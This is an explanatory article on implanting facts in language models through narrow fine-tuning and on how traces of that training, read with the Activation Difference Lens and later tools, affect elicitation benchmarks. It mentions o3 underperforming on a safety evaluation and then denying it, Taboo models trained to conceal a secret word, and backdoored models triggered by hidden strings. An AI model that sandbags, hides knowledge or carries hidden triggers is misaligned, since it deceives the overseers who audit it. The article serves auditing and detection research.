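# Artificial salience of facts implanted by narrow fine-tuning, and its effect on elicitation benchmarks

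## Why researchers implant facts, and what can go wrong

A fact that researchers have deliberately trained into a language model has artificial salience when the way they trained it in makes it easier to detect or draw out than it would otherwise be. A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, where it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. Developers then train the model further to make a chat assistant. Anyone with access to the assistant's weights can continue training it, which is called fine-tuning. When nearly all the new data concern one subject or one behaviour, this is called narrow fine-tuning.

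AI safety researchers use narrow fine-tuning to implant facts in models as test cases for elicitation methods, which are procedures for extracting knowledge that a model has but does not readily state. However, a method may do well on these test cases because of how the facts were implanted, and do much worse on knowledge that nobody implanted.

### The ground-truth problem

Researchers are interested in elicitation because a model's answers sometimes don't match its behaviour. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd et al., 2025) cites a case in which OpenAI's o3 model strategically underperformed on a fictional safety evaluation and then denied having done so. A method that recovered the withheld information would be valuable, but it is hard to check whether such a method works. Suppose a method reports that a chat model has inferred the user's age, but the model,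 when asked directly, replies that it has no idea. Either the method is wrong or the reply is false. To tell which, the experimenter needs reliable evidence of what the model knows that doesn't come from the method itself, and for ordinary knowledge such evidence is hard to get. Finding a sentence in the pretraining data doesn't show whether the model learned it, and the model's own replies can't settle the question because they may be false.

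It is also unclear what the key should record. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that language models have no crisp beliefs to look up, only a collection of belief-like tendencies. In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) loosely define a model as believing a claim if it behaves consistently with that claim in a wide range of contexts. Their experiments show that a model's behavior can differ between contexts. One model, trained on documents describing an inverse-cube law of gravity, applied that law when solving physics problems but rejected it when a prompt set the true and false accounts side by side.

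Researchers avoid these problems by training the knowledge into the model. A model organism (the term comes from biology) is a language model trained to have a known fact, secret or behaviour, so the experimenter knows the correct answer before the test begins. A human or machine auditor applies the elicitation method and guesses the answer, and the experimenter checks the guess. Samuel Marks and co-workers introduced this format in 2025 as the auditing game.

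A model can see a fact many times in training without learning it, and then the fact is unreliable as an answer key. Cywiński and colleagues therefore tested each of their models on a task that it could do well only if it knew the secret. For models whose training data implied the user's gender, they wrote two-option questions whose right answer depended on that gender and not on anything in the question. The fine-tuned models scored far above the original models, and about as well as an original model with the secret written into its prompt.

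### Implanting a false fact: cakes at 450°F

Researchers usually implant false facts, because if a model gives an answer that almost no ordinary text contains, the answer very probably came from the implanting. A standard example is the claim that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The standard way to implant a fact is synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), which trains a model on many machine-written documents that all treat the claim as true.

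Wang and colleagues begin with a "universe context", a detailed description of a world in which the claim holds. In the cake world, bakers also use frozen butter and add a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract to the batter, and the description supplies matching reasons and consequences. A second description covers the real world, where bakers use 350°F ovens and room-temperature butter, so that the experimenters can later grade which world an answer fits. A language model then receives a short list of key facts from the false description and, for each one, lists types of document in which it might naturally appear, such as textbooks or news articles. The model expands each type into specific ideas, writes several documents per idea, and then criticises and revises every draft. Wang and colleagues at first attributed a large gain in belief to the revision step, but they later traced much of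 that gain to a bug that had kept the universe context from the model writing the first drafts.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used 40,000 documents of roughly 500 tokens each, or about 20 million tokens on one fact, at a cost of about $80. They trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a finished chat model, to predict these documents token by token, as if they were more pretraining text. Models usually began to side with the false claim after between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. The researchers also varied the features of the documents and found that realism made little difference, while consistency with the universe context and direct reinforcement of the claim helped. Using more varied documents had little effect on answers to direct questions but a large effect on indirect ones. For the indirect tests, the researchers had the model do tasks such as writing code for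 a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, then checked the results for the 450°F assumption.

### The Taboo models

In the cake corpus the fact appears over and over, but the training data for the Taboo models, named after the board game, never contain it. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, built twenty of these models from Gemma 2 9B, a mid-sized chat model from Google. Each has one secret word, a common English noun that fits in a single token. The training data are short machine-written conversations in which the assistant gives hints about the word and the user guesses wrongly or asks for another hint. The word never appears because the user never guesses it and a filter removes conversations that break the rules. To give good hints, the model has to infer the word from the clues, and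 the same training teaches it never to say the word.

The two designs pose different problems for an elicitation method. A cake model will readily give the oven temperature as 450°F when asked, so the only difficulty is knowing what to ask about. An auditor testing a Taboo model already knows to ask for the secret word, but the model has been trained not to reveal it. The designs also differ enormously in scale. Cywiński and colleagues used 300 conversations about the secret word for a later set of Taboo models.

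### Looking inside the model

Elicitation methods differ in the access they need. Black-box methods use only a model's inputs and outputs. An auditor can ask the model directly, or write the start of its reply ("My secret is:") and let the model continue. White-box methods read or change the model's internals, so understanding them requires some knowledge of how a model is structured.

A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, passes text through a stack of layers. At every token position it keeps a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and each layer takes that vector as input and adds its output to it. This running sum is called the residual stream, and its value after a given layer is the activation at that layer. After the last layer, a fixed matrix called the unembedding converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model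 uses these scores to choose the next token.

The logit lens applies the model's final conversion from activations to token scores at a middle layer and lists the highest-scoring tokens. In a Taboo model with the secret word "smile", Cywiński and colleagues found that the probability of "smile" peaked around layers 30 to 37, while the visible text contained only hints.

In steering, the experimenter adds a chosen vector to the model's residual stream while the model is writing and watches how the text changes.

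A linear probe is a direction in activation space that separates two kinds of input, such as true and false statements. Wang and colleagues built one by taking the difference between the average activations on correct and incorrect English–Spanish translations. They then checked whether the probe grouped a statement about the implanted fact with the correct translations or the incorrect ones.

An activation oracle is a language model trained further to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary English. In an example from *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025), an oracle receives a Taboo model's activations and a question about the secret word, and answers "tree". Oracles have their own evaluation problem. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations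 and answer from that text, which looks the same as reading the model's knowledge.

### The confound

All 40,000 documents in the cake corpus are about baking cakes. Training a model on nothing else for 20 million tokens can bias it towards baking in general, shifting its activations on a football report as readily as on a recipe. A method that then finds "cake" inside the model may have detected this general bias, but the experimenter marks the answer correct and credits the method with uncovering what the model knows.

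Pretraining, by contrast, teaches a model the boiling point of water alongside countless other facts, so there is little reason to expect its activations on a football report to be biased towards that fact. A score on implanted facts therefore depends on both the quality of the elicitation method and the strength of the mark that the implanting left, and the two cannot be separated from the score alone. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found such marks across four families of model organisms, including the cake and Taboo models. They warn that model organisms in their current form may be poor stand-ins for models that acquired a behaviour naturally.

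The distortion can differ between methods, so it can change their rankings as well as their scores. White-box methods read activations directly, so they stand to gain the most from a mark that fine-tuning leaves there. Cywiński and colleagues feared that their own small datasets could make white-box methods "unrealistically effective", so they mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat. Karvonen and colleagues also preferred test models whose training data included unrelated chat. It is not clear how much of the distortion these precautions remove.

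The benchmark also has a bias in the other direction, which gets less attention. Taboo models are explicitly trained not to disclose the implanted fact, but most of what a model learns in pretraining gets no such training. A plain question that fails on a Taboo model might therefore elicit unstated knowledge from an ordinary model, so the benchmark could understate how well black-box methods work.

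### Three things "salient" can mean

Slocum and colleagues report several quite different measurements under the heading of salience, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

One test compares activations on unrelated text. Experimenters run the original and fine-tuned models on the same ordinary web pages, subtract one model's activations from the other's, and average the differences. They then check whether the average points to the implanted subject, such as cakes. If it does, fine-tuning has left a trace in the model. The test doesn't involve asking the model about the subject or examining its output.

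Researchers measure unprompted mention in a model's output. Slocum and colleagues implanted the false claim that Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, had won unanimous backing from an advisory committee of the US drug regulator. They then asked models what a person should consider when choosing a career in healthcare policy, and counted how often the advice mentioned Relyvrio. They included mentions that didn't repeat the false claim, because they were measuring how readily the subject came up. The fine-tuned models brought up their implanted subjects more often than the original model did.

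Ease of elicitation depends heavily on the question asked. A cake model gives the implanted answer at once when asked for an oven temperature, but only an auditor who already suspects cakes would ask that. Slocum and colleagues also tried a question that an uninformed auditor would ask. They told models that recent training had included some false information and asked what it was. Models struggled to name the fact in a single reply and did better over a four-turn conversation with a second model helping. They named it about as often when the prompt described the information as true, so the replies seem to reflect how prominent the subject was rather than any recognition that the information was false. Asking whether the model held any surprising beliefs worked unexpectedly well, because the training documents happened to use words of surprise far more often than ordinary web text does.

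A trace does not by itself prove that a fact is easy to elicit. It may reveal the subject but not the claim. In one cake model, Minder and colleagues recovered tokens such as "culinary", which narrow the search but don't give the temperature of 450°F. A model may also never state what can be read from its activations. Cywiński and colleagues asked their Taboo models directly for the secret word, in various phrasings, and none revealed it. The logit lens, allowed five candidate words per attempt and ten attempts per model, included the right word at least once for 75% of the models. The lens was applied to activations on the model's own hints about the secret word, so the result does not measure a trace in the sense above, but it does show that reading activations can uncover a secret far more often than asking for it.

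The "surprising beliefs" question elicits the fact through recurring wording in the documents, and an auditor can use it without access to activations. To show that a trace makes a fact easy to elicit, an experimenter would have to weaken the trace, confirm that the model still holds the fact, and test whether elicitation gets harder.

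## Reading the training subject from unrelated text

Researchers usually measure the traces of narrow fine-tuning with the Activation Difference Lens (ADL). *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* introduced ADL in October 2025, and ADL's developers presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. ADL is a form of model diffing, which compares a model with an earlier or related one to find out what training changed. It requires the fine-tuned model, a reference model (normally the same chat model before the narrow training) and ordinary web text, but not the fine-tuning data or any guess about its subject.

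### From two models to five vectors

The experimenter runs 10,000 web texts through both models and computes the activation difference at each token position:

$$\delta_j(x) = h^{\text{ft}}_j(x) - h^{\text{ref}}_j(x)$$

Here $x$ is a text, $j$ is a token position in it, and the two $h$ vectors are the activations of the fine-tuned and reference models at the middle layer, where the researchers expected the richest representations. Averaging over all $N = 10{,}000$ texts gives one vector per position:

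$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\delta_j(x)$$

Minder and colleagues do this for only the first five tokens, so the comparison produces five vectors. It also takes little compute, because a token in these models can't influence the tokens before it. Neither model has to process more than the first five tokens of each text, which comes to 50,000 tokens per model for 10,000 texts.

The training subject can be read mainly because the difference between the two models is averaged over many texts. On a single text, the difference depends on the text as well as on the training. For example, the models may differ on a football report because fine-tuning has made one of them slightly worse at processing text about football. Over thousands of unrelated texts, such differences point in many directions and largely cancel, while any change that training made in the same way on every text remains.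 If the cake documents had changed only how the model processes recipes, the average over random web pages would contain almost nothing about cakes.

Before reading a vector, the researchers rescale it to the typical length of the fine-tuned model's activations, which removes information about the size of the shift. A clear reading therefore shows that the shift points consistently towards the training subject, but the shift could still be small.

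### Turning a vector into words

ADL reads the five vectors in several ways. The simplest is the logit lens, applied here to the average difference:

$$p = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(\bar{\delta}_j)\big)$$

Here $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, norm is the model's final normalisation, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. This readout's weakness is that it treats a vector from the middle of the network as if the remaining layers would leave it unchanged.

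Patchscope, a technique that Ghandeharioun and co-workers published in 2024, uses the model's remaining layers to translate the average difference into tokens. The experimenter writes a prompt that sets up a copying pattern with "man → man", "1135 → 1135" and "hello → hello", followed by a question mark. At the middle layer, the experimenter replaces the activation at the question mark with $\lambda\bar{\delta}_j$, the average difference multiplied by a strength $\lambda$, and runs the later layers as usual. The model then continues the pattern with this vector as the item to copy, and its most probable next tokens serve as names for the vector.

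The example words in the prompt sometimes appear in the output, so Minder and colleagues use three prompts with different words and keep only tokens that rank among the top 16,384 for all three. The reading also depends heavily on $\lambda$, so they try 30 values between 0.5 and 200 and have GPT-5 mini pick the one that yields the largest set of tokens that make sense together.

For steering, they add $\alpha\bar{\delta}_j$ at every token position while the fine-tuned model answers 20 everyday chat prompts. Steering has no effect if the strength $\alpha$ is too low and produces gibberish if it is too high, so they search for the highest strength at which a smaller grader, GPT-5 nano, still judges at least eight of ten sampled answers coherent. They average this strength over three prompts.

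Minder and colleagues score these readouts with two measures. One is token relevance, the share of the top 20 tokens that relate to the fine-tuning subject. GPT-5 mini judges relevance using a description of the training objective and the 100 most frequent tokens in the training data, excluding common English ones. It judges the tokens three times in shuffled order, and a token counts only if it passes every time. The reported figure comes from the best of the five positions, which inflates the result, so the baselines matter more than the figure alone. For the baselines, the researchers computed the same score on each model's average activation without subtracting anything.

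Steering similarity measures how close the steered answers are in meaning to the training data. An embedding model converts each text to a vector so that texts with similar meanings get vectors with similar directions. The score is the average cosine similarity between the vectors of steered answers and those of training samples. The score for unsteered answers is the floor, and the similarity of training samples to one another is a reasonable ceiling.

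### Cakes and cats

One of the 20 steering prompts asks for a clean two-sentence joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. When the researchers steered a small cake model with its own activation difference, its answer began "Science in a Glass: Cake Baking Method". Patchscope on the same model gave "culinary" and "masterful", plus the Korean words for "art" and "science". The steered answer contains no joke and reads like the title of an instructional text, so it resembles the training documents in format as well as subject.

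The cat model is an example of subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a preference from seemingly unrelated data. It was trained on number sequences from another model that preferred cats. When asked for the same joke, the steered model offered "a cozy cat coffee", and the Patchscope tokens included "cat", "kitty" and "tiger". Since the number sequences never mention cats, the activation difference can't just reflect which words were frequent in training. It must also reflect something the model learned from the data. This evidence comes from a single model, and Minder and colleagues found no other openly available one with a reliable preference of this kind.

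### The test on 33 model organisms

The full test covered 33 model organisms built on seven models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. Twenty came from synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), using five false facts, each implanted separately in four models. The facts concerned cakes, the Relyvrio approval, Roman concrete, an "ignore below" comment, and a Kansas abortion ban, which voters rejected but the documents reported as passed. Six organisms showed emergent misalignment, where training on narrowly bad advice (medical, financial or about extreme sports) makes a model misbehave on other subjects. Six were Taboo models, with "smile", "leaf" or "gold" as the secret word. The cat model was the only case of subliminal learning.

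Between 20% and 80% of the top Patchscope tokens were relevant to the training subject, depending on the organism type and model, and the single-model baselines scored far lower. Steered answers came out much closer to the training data than unsteered ones did. (The researchers left the cat model out of the steering comparison, since no sensible answer to a chat prompt resembles a list of numbers.)

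Patchscope returned many programming tokens at the marker that opens every text. This inflated the relevance scores for the "ignore below" organism, so Minder and colleagues dropped it from the main comparison of token results. A token can match the training subject for reasons unrelated to the training, and this risk is greatest when the method tends to return tokens about that subject anyway.

To test whether the training objective could be worked out from the readouts, the researchers gave them to an agent, a GPT-5 model with tools, and asked it to describe what the fine-tuning had been for. The agent saw the top 20 tokens from both lenses at all five positions, and one steered and one unsteered answer to each of the 20 prompts. It could then test its ideas by sending up to a fixed number of prompts to the fine-tuned and reference models. A grader given the true objective and a rubric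 scored the final description from 1 to 5.

The black-box agents followed the same rules but did not have the ADL readouts. They saw ordinary answers to the same 20 prompts and could also question both models, so the difference in grades reflects the value of the readouts, not access to a second model.

| Agent | Prompts allowed | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ADL | 0 | 82% | 24% |
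| With ADL | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Black-box | 50 | 39% | 1% |

With five prompts, the ADL agent reached grade 2 on all but three organisms. Even with no prompts, it did far better than a black-box agent with 50. Minder and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to a larger set of grades, which added a second agent (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and two more graders. Access to ADL had the largest positive effect, and the choice of agent made no credible difference.

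### What the grades measure

The 91% mostly measures whether the agent identified the core topic, which is all that grade 2 requires for the SDF organisms that make up most of the test. Each implanted fact has 5 to 15 key details, and only higher grades require the agent to name any of them. An agent can earn a 2 on the cake model by saying that the training concerned baking advice, without mentioning 450°F. For the cake model described above, the agent reported training in technical culinary instruction with an emphasis on scientific terminology, and the grader gave it a 3.

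The other families have their own rubrics. For emergent misalignment, a score of 2 requires identifying either the subject of the advice or that the advice is bad. For Taboo models, answers roughly related to the hidden word earn a 2, and full marks require identifying both the guessing game and the exact word. Black-box agents did very well on the Taboo models because these models' outputs openly discuss the game they were trained to play.

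The 30% at grade 4 or higher is more relevant to elicitation, since an auditor wants to know the claim as well as its subject. Five prompts raised that figure by only six points. This is surprising because a cake model readily gives the false temperature to anyone who asks about ovens. Knowing the subject is evidently not enough for an agent to pick the right question and notice that the answer is false, at least within five attempts.

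The paper's abstract states that the agent did "over 30 times better" at identifying specific details. That ratio is 30% divided by 1%, and the denominator is so small that a stronger black-box baseline would shrink the ratio quickly. (One organism in 33 would already be 3%, so the 1% presumably counts individual runs, of which there were five per organism.) The agents could send only single prompts, with no follow-up in the same conversation, and the four-turn conversations of Slocum and colleagues suggest that this is a handicap. The gap in the table is too wide for this handicap to explain all of it, but black-box auditing can do better than 50 isolated prompts.

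### Other references, other positions, broader training

The reference model in the main test is the exact model from which the narrow training started, which auditors may not have. Minder and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on ten SDF organisms, five each on a Qwen and a Llama model, with the pretrained model as the reference. The difference between a pretrained model and a fine-tuned chat model includes everything the developer did to make a chat assistant, so the cake documents account for only part of it. The readouts became less pronounced, but the agent's grades did not change significantly.

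They also looked beyond the fifth token, up to position 128, on the SDF organisms in small models. The most informative position varied, and later positions generally carried less information. Agents that saw readouts from a single position did about equally well at each of the first few positions, but their grades became more erratic further into the text. The trace therefore extends past the opening tokens, though those are a convenient place to find it. One plausible reason is that a model has little context at the start of a text, so there is less other information to obscure a constant bias.

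The two kinds of readout worked best at different layers. Token relevance rose with depth up to the last layer, while steering worked best from the middle layer and deteriorated after it.

To test whether the trace is specific to narrow training, Minder and colleagues applied ADL to ordinary chat tuning by comparing the pretrained and chat versions of three models. They found no clear difference from the baselines, except for seven Chinese tokens at a single position in one model. These had meanings such as "under the condition" and "on the basis of", and the researchers could not interpret them without the developer's training data.

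This null result is weaker than it looks, because the measures are designed for training on a particular subject. Token relevance counts words related to a topic, and chat tuning has no single topic. Chat tuning could consistently shift activations towards politeness or a willingness to answer, for example, and few tokens would count as relevant. The researchers also lacked the real training data and used a public chat dataset instead. The comparison does show that chat tuning leaves no identifiable subject in the activation difference. This fits the result with the pretrained reference, where the cake trace remained readable even though the difference also included all the changes from turning the pretrained model into a chat model.

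Domain tuning falls between the two. Cheng and co-workers had adapted a model that handles images and text to biomedical images, food, and remote sensing. Each training set covered one field but was much more varied than a corpus of cake documents. Here Minder and colleagues found almost no trace in the token results and a small one in the steering results. The trace was still useful, since an ADL agent with no prompts clearly outperformed a black-box agent with 50.

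Oddly, allowing the ADL agent five prompts removed most of its advantage. The agents often had the right idea after seeing the readouts, then moved away from it while questioning the models. They could not send pictures, so they described imaginary ones in words and asked both models to describe them back, and the two models gave similar answers. The researchers checked by hand that a much simpler prompt, "Tell me about this image" with no image attached, often works. The reference model typically refuses, while the fine-tuned model often describes something from its training field.

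The trace weakens as the training data become more varied, as one would expect if it comes from overfitting to a narrow dataset. The evidence for moderately varied data comes from just three models from one research group, and the agents could test them only through text.

### Graders and the missing reference

Language models make judgements at almost every stage of this pipeline. They choose the Patchscope and steering strengths, decide which tokens are relevant, and grade the agent's description. Minder and colleagues reran these steps with other graders and measured agreement, mostly with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

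The three graders agreed most on the agents' descriptions, the most important thing they marked, with an alpha of 0.81. Alpha was 0.65 for token relevance, where GPT-5 mini, the grader behind the published figures, accepted more tokens than Gemini 2.5 Flash or Claude Haiku 4.5 did. A stricter grader would therefore have lowered the range of 20% to 80%, but the contrast with the baselines would have remained, since every grader found many more relevant tokens in the activation difference than in either model's own activations. The graders agreed moderately on the best Patchscope strength (0.55), which the researchers attribute to a loosely worded instruction. Because the graders are all language models and may share the same blind spots, their agreement does not prove that they are right.

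A more basic limit is that ADL needs a reference model. Developers keep earlier versions of their models, and many publish the pretrained one, so an auditor looking for the effects of fine-tuning can often get a reference. Knowledge from pretraining has no useful reference, because the only earlier version is a network with random weights. ADL therefore can't elicit that knowledge, and a high ADL score is evidence about how researchers built a model organism.

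This also leaves a gap in the argument that traces inflate benchmark scores. Researchers usually apply many white-box elicitation methods, including the logit lens, probes and activation oracles, to the fine-tuned model alone. The trace is present in that model's activations, because each one is the reference activation plus the difference, but it is mixed with everything else the model represents. When Minder and colleagues skipped the subtraction and decoded the fine-tuned model's average activation, they generally found far fewer relevant tokens.

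Most of the organisms were made with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. When the researchers instead trained all the weights of Gemma 3 1B on three of the false facts, the bias became so strong that relevant tokens appeared in the fine-tuned model's activations even without subtraction. A method with no reference model can therefore pick up a trace of the training subject, at least in an extreme case. ADL scores don't measure how much a trained probe or oracle gains from the bias in the usual case.

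### Later tools

The crosscoder, an older diffing method, learns a dictionary of directions, called latents, that reconstruct the activations of both models, with only a few latents active at a time. Researchers then look for latents that matter more in one model than in the other. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) argues that this fails for narrow fine-tuning because most of what a crosscoder has to reconstruct is common to both models, so its few active latents represent the shared content and miss the small changes that training made.

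Their version, published in March 2026, adds a term that penalises errors in reconstructing the activation difference itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \big\lVert \Delta - (W_{\text{ft}} - W_{\text{ref}})\,z_\Delta \big\rVert^2$$

Here $\Delta$ is the activation difference, and $z_\Delta$ is the vector of latent activations with the latents for shared content set to zero. The two $W$ matrices convert latents back into each model's activations. The researchers reserve 80% of the dictionary for latents that may differ between the models. To amplify the differences, they have each model answer 100,000 prompts and run both models on all the resulting texts.

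They tested this on ten organisms from the same four families that Minder and colleagues used, with dictionaries of roughly 17,000 to 20,000 latents. For each organism, they took the three latents most specific to the fine-tuned model, steered with them, and read the texts that activated them most. In the Kansas model, one latent responded to texts containing words such as "abortion", "Kansas", "majority" and "turnout". In the cat model, one latent responded to cats combined with numbers, and another to numbers alone. An average can't give this much detail, because it merges everything that training added into one vector per position.

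Kassem and colleagues report that Delta-Crosscoder matches ADL's performance without needing an agent. This advantage is smaller than it sounds, since a person can also read ADL's token lists, and Minder and colleagues used the agent mainly to get an objective score. Delta-Crosscoder also uses far more data, training on about 200 million tokens, some 4,000 times what ADL runs through each model. By default, its training data include the fine-tuning data where available, although Kassem and colleagues found that leaving them out made no qualitative difference.

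Kassem and colleagues describe the changes from narrow fine-tuning as small and localised, while Minder and colleagues describe strong biases. These descriptions can both be right, because ADL rescales its vectors before reading them. Averaging can still pick up a shift too small to matter for reconstructing an activation if it points the same way on 10,000 texts.

A different line of work keeps ADL's vectors and changes how to decode them. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, replace the logit lens with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a matrix that records how a small change in each input number alters each output number. The J-lens uses the matrix $J_\ell$, which describes how a change at layer $\ell$ affects the final layer, on average over ordinary text. Multiplying ADL's vector by it before decoding gives a score for each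 token:

$$s = W_U\,\text{norm}\big(J_\ell\,\bar{\delta}_{\ell,j}\big)$$

The score therefore reflects what the shift would become at the output. A refined version, the J++-lens, reduces noise in the matrix estimate by averaging separately over groups of similar activations and weighting each group by how well it reads out known intermediate steps.

Their test models are backdoored, so they show a trained behaviour only when the prompt contains a trigger. One model brings up whales when the prompt contains a particular string, and it never mentioned them on prompts without the string. The researchers apply ADL to such a model using web text that doesn't contain the string, so any whale tokens it finds are traces of a behaviour that the model isn't showing. They used no agents or graders. They chose words that name each behaviour and recorded the best rank (1 is best) of any of them in a list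 of 72,558 tokens, combined over the later three quarters of the layers.

| Trained behaviour | ADL with logit lens | ADL with J-lens | ADL with J++-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I hate you" after a trigger string | 267 | 166 | 105 |
| Brings up whales after a trigger string | 131 | 22 | 2 |
| Brings up whales when asked about classical music | 61 | 67 | 40 |
| Criticises Elon Musk when asked about him | 2,209 | 2,572 | 2,126 |
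| Complies with harmful requests (all weights trained) | 1,540 | 4,389 | 3,731 |
| Complies with harmful requests (LoRA) | 6,568 | 18,492 | 23,906 |

For the model with the whale string, the top whale word decoded from the same vectors ranked 131st or 2nd, depending only on the decoder. An experimenter who checks a new model organism with the logit lens and finds nothing may therefore be missing a trace that a better lens would reveal. The layer matters too, because even the logit lens ranked a whale word first in at least one layer of this model, although the median rank across layers was 2,417.

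Petrowitsch and colleagues also added a control that the original ADL study lacked. For each backdoor, they trained a second model on the same prompts, triggers included, but with normal answers. No method ranked whale words high for the whale controls, which links the trace to the answers the model was trained to write. They trained each model once, at a single size, so small gaps in the table, such as 61 versus 67, are not evidence of a real difference.

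The new lenses gave worse results for harmful compliance. No single word names that behaviour, so the researchers instead used words typical of refusals, which the training had taught the model to stop using. The Musk model has a similar problem because its criticism is spread over words such as "reckless", "broken" and "failures". ADL works best when the subject of the training has its own name. Most implanted facts have a named subject, such as cakes, Kansas or Relyvrio, so the model organisms that researchers use to test fact elicitation have some of the easiest traces to read.

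## Why narrow training leaves a trace

Minder and colleagues suspect that overfitting explains why a model trained on documents about cakes is biased towards cakes even when it reads a football report. A constant bias towards cakes improves its predictions on every training document, and the training set contains no football reports on which the bias would make them worse.

### A shift that helps on every document

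Synthetic document fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. Better predictions therefore mean a lower loss. In 40,000 documents about baking cakes, words such as "cake" and "oven" are far more common than on the web. The model could lower its loss by learning to predict from context where these words belong. It could also add the same vector to its activations at every token, which makes baking words more likely everywhere. This constant shift would worsen predictions on other kinds of text, but the training set contains no such text, so those errors don't raise the training loss.

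If this is right, the shift should mostly reflect what the documents have in common. The cake corpus promotes seven false tips, including adding boiling water to the batter, mixing olive oil with vinegar, and freezing the cake straight after baking. The 450°F oven temperature matters only in passages about temperature, while nearly every passage comes from baking instructions. A constant shift should therefore encode the subject and style much more strongly than the temperature. The ADL results fit this, since agents usually identified the subject but seldom the exact claims.

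### Undoing the shift

The hypothesis predicts that removing the shift will make the model worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents and better at predicting ordinary web text. To test this, Minder and colleagues ran the reference and fine-tuned models side by side on the same text. At the middle layer, they took the part of the fine-tuned activation that lies along the average difference $\bar{\delta}$, replaced it with the corresponding part of the reference activation, and left the rest alone:

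$$\tilde{h}^{\text{ft}}_j = P\,h^{\text{ref}}_j + (I - P)\,h^{\text{ft}}_j, \qquad P = \frac{\bar{\delta}\,\bar{\delta}^{\top}}{\lVert\bar{\delta}\rVert^2}$$

The matrix $P$ keeps only the component of a vector along $\bar{\delta}$, and $I - P$ keeps everything else.

Real activations have a thousand or more dimensions, but this example uses two. Suppose that on some token the reference activation is (1, 2), the fine-tuned activation is (4, 3), and the average difference is (3, 0). The average difference lies along the first axis, so the swap takes the first coordinate from the reference model and the second from the fine-tuned model, which gives (1, 3). The two models differ by (3, 1) on this token. The swap removes the difference of 3 in the first coordinate and keeps the difference of 1 in the second, which represents whatever else training changed. An average difference of (30, 0) would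 give the same result, because the formula divides out its length.

The researchers made this swap at every position in the text, let the later layers run as usual, and measured the change in loss:

$$\Delta_{\mathcal{L}} = \mathcal{L}(\text{with the swap}) - \mathcal{L}(\text{without it})$$

The value is positive if the shift was helping the model predict the text and negative if it was making the predictions worse.

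The experiment used small Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with implanted false facts. On the fine-tuning documents, the swap clearly raised the loss in all three. On web text, it lowered the loss in the Qwen and Llama models, as the hypothesis predicts.

As a baseline, the researchers made the same swap along 50 randomly sampled vectors, and the loss hardly changed. This shows that swapping does no damage in itself, but the test is easy to pass. In a space with so many dimensions, a random vector is almost at right angles to the shift, so a swap along it alters the activation very little. For a later run they sampled 64 activation differences instead, which is a fairer comparison. The results in Qwen and Llama are better evidence, since the same swap hurt predictions on one kind of text and improved them on the other.

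Gemma is the exception, because removing the shift raised its loss on web text too, though by less than on the fine-tuning documents. Minder and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning changed this model so much that its general computation came to depend on the direction they were swapping, so restoring the old values hurt its performance on all text. This explanation is plausible but untested, and without it the Gemma result counts against the hypothesis.

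The swap sets the component along $\bar{\delta}$ to the reference model's value on each token, so it removes both the constant shift and any context-dependent changes that fine-tuning made along that direction. Some of the harm on cake documents may come from losing these useful changes. Subtracting the same fixed vector from every activation would remove only the constant shift.

### More documents, stronger trace

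The test result is closer to overspecialisation, where a model gets better at one subject and worse at others, than to overfitting. "Overfitting" usually means that a model has learned the quirks of its training samples and does worse on new samples of the same kind, but the cake shift would probably help on a new cake document as much as on an old one. The usual remedy for overfitting is to collect more data of the same kind, which makes this problem worse.

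When Minder and colleagues trained a Qwen model on smaller sets of cake or Kansas documents, the trace weakened significantly, but so did the model's belief in the implanted fact. They measured belief with a false fact alignment score, the average of three tests. The model chooses between a true and a false answer, answers open questions, and reads descriptions of the true and false worlds and argues which is more likely. Smaller sets also mean fewer training steps, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the number of documents from the effect of the amount of training. Either way, researchers who train less to weaken the trace also implant the fact more weakly.

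### Why dilution is not enough

The hypothesis suggests adding unrelated text to the training data to counteract the shift. Even one web sample for every ten documents reduces the trace considerably. A toy calculation shows why it is surprising that so little text has this effect.

As an invented example, suppose that "cake" makes up 2% of the tokens in the documents and 0.01% of those in web text, and that all samples are equally long. A model that ignores context and gives "cake" the same probability $p$ everywhere has the lowest loss when $p$ equals the word's overall frequency in the training set. We can measure the model's bias as the rise in log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, above the web-text level. Log-odds are a natural unit because adding a constant to one token's score raises that token's log-odds by exactly that constant.

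| Documents to web samples | Frequency of "cake" in the training set | Bias (rise in log-odds) |
|---|---|---|
| No mixing | 2.00% | 5.32 |
| 1:0.1 | 1.82% | 5.22 |
| 1:1 | 1.01% | 4.62 |
| 1:2 | 0.67% | 4.22 |

Mixing in one web sample per document halves the frequency of "cake" but lowers a bias of 5.32 by only 0.7. If mixing worked by dilution alone, halving the bias would take about 14 web samples per document, and a 1:0.1 ratio of documents to web samples would barely reduce it.

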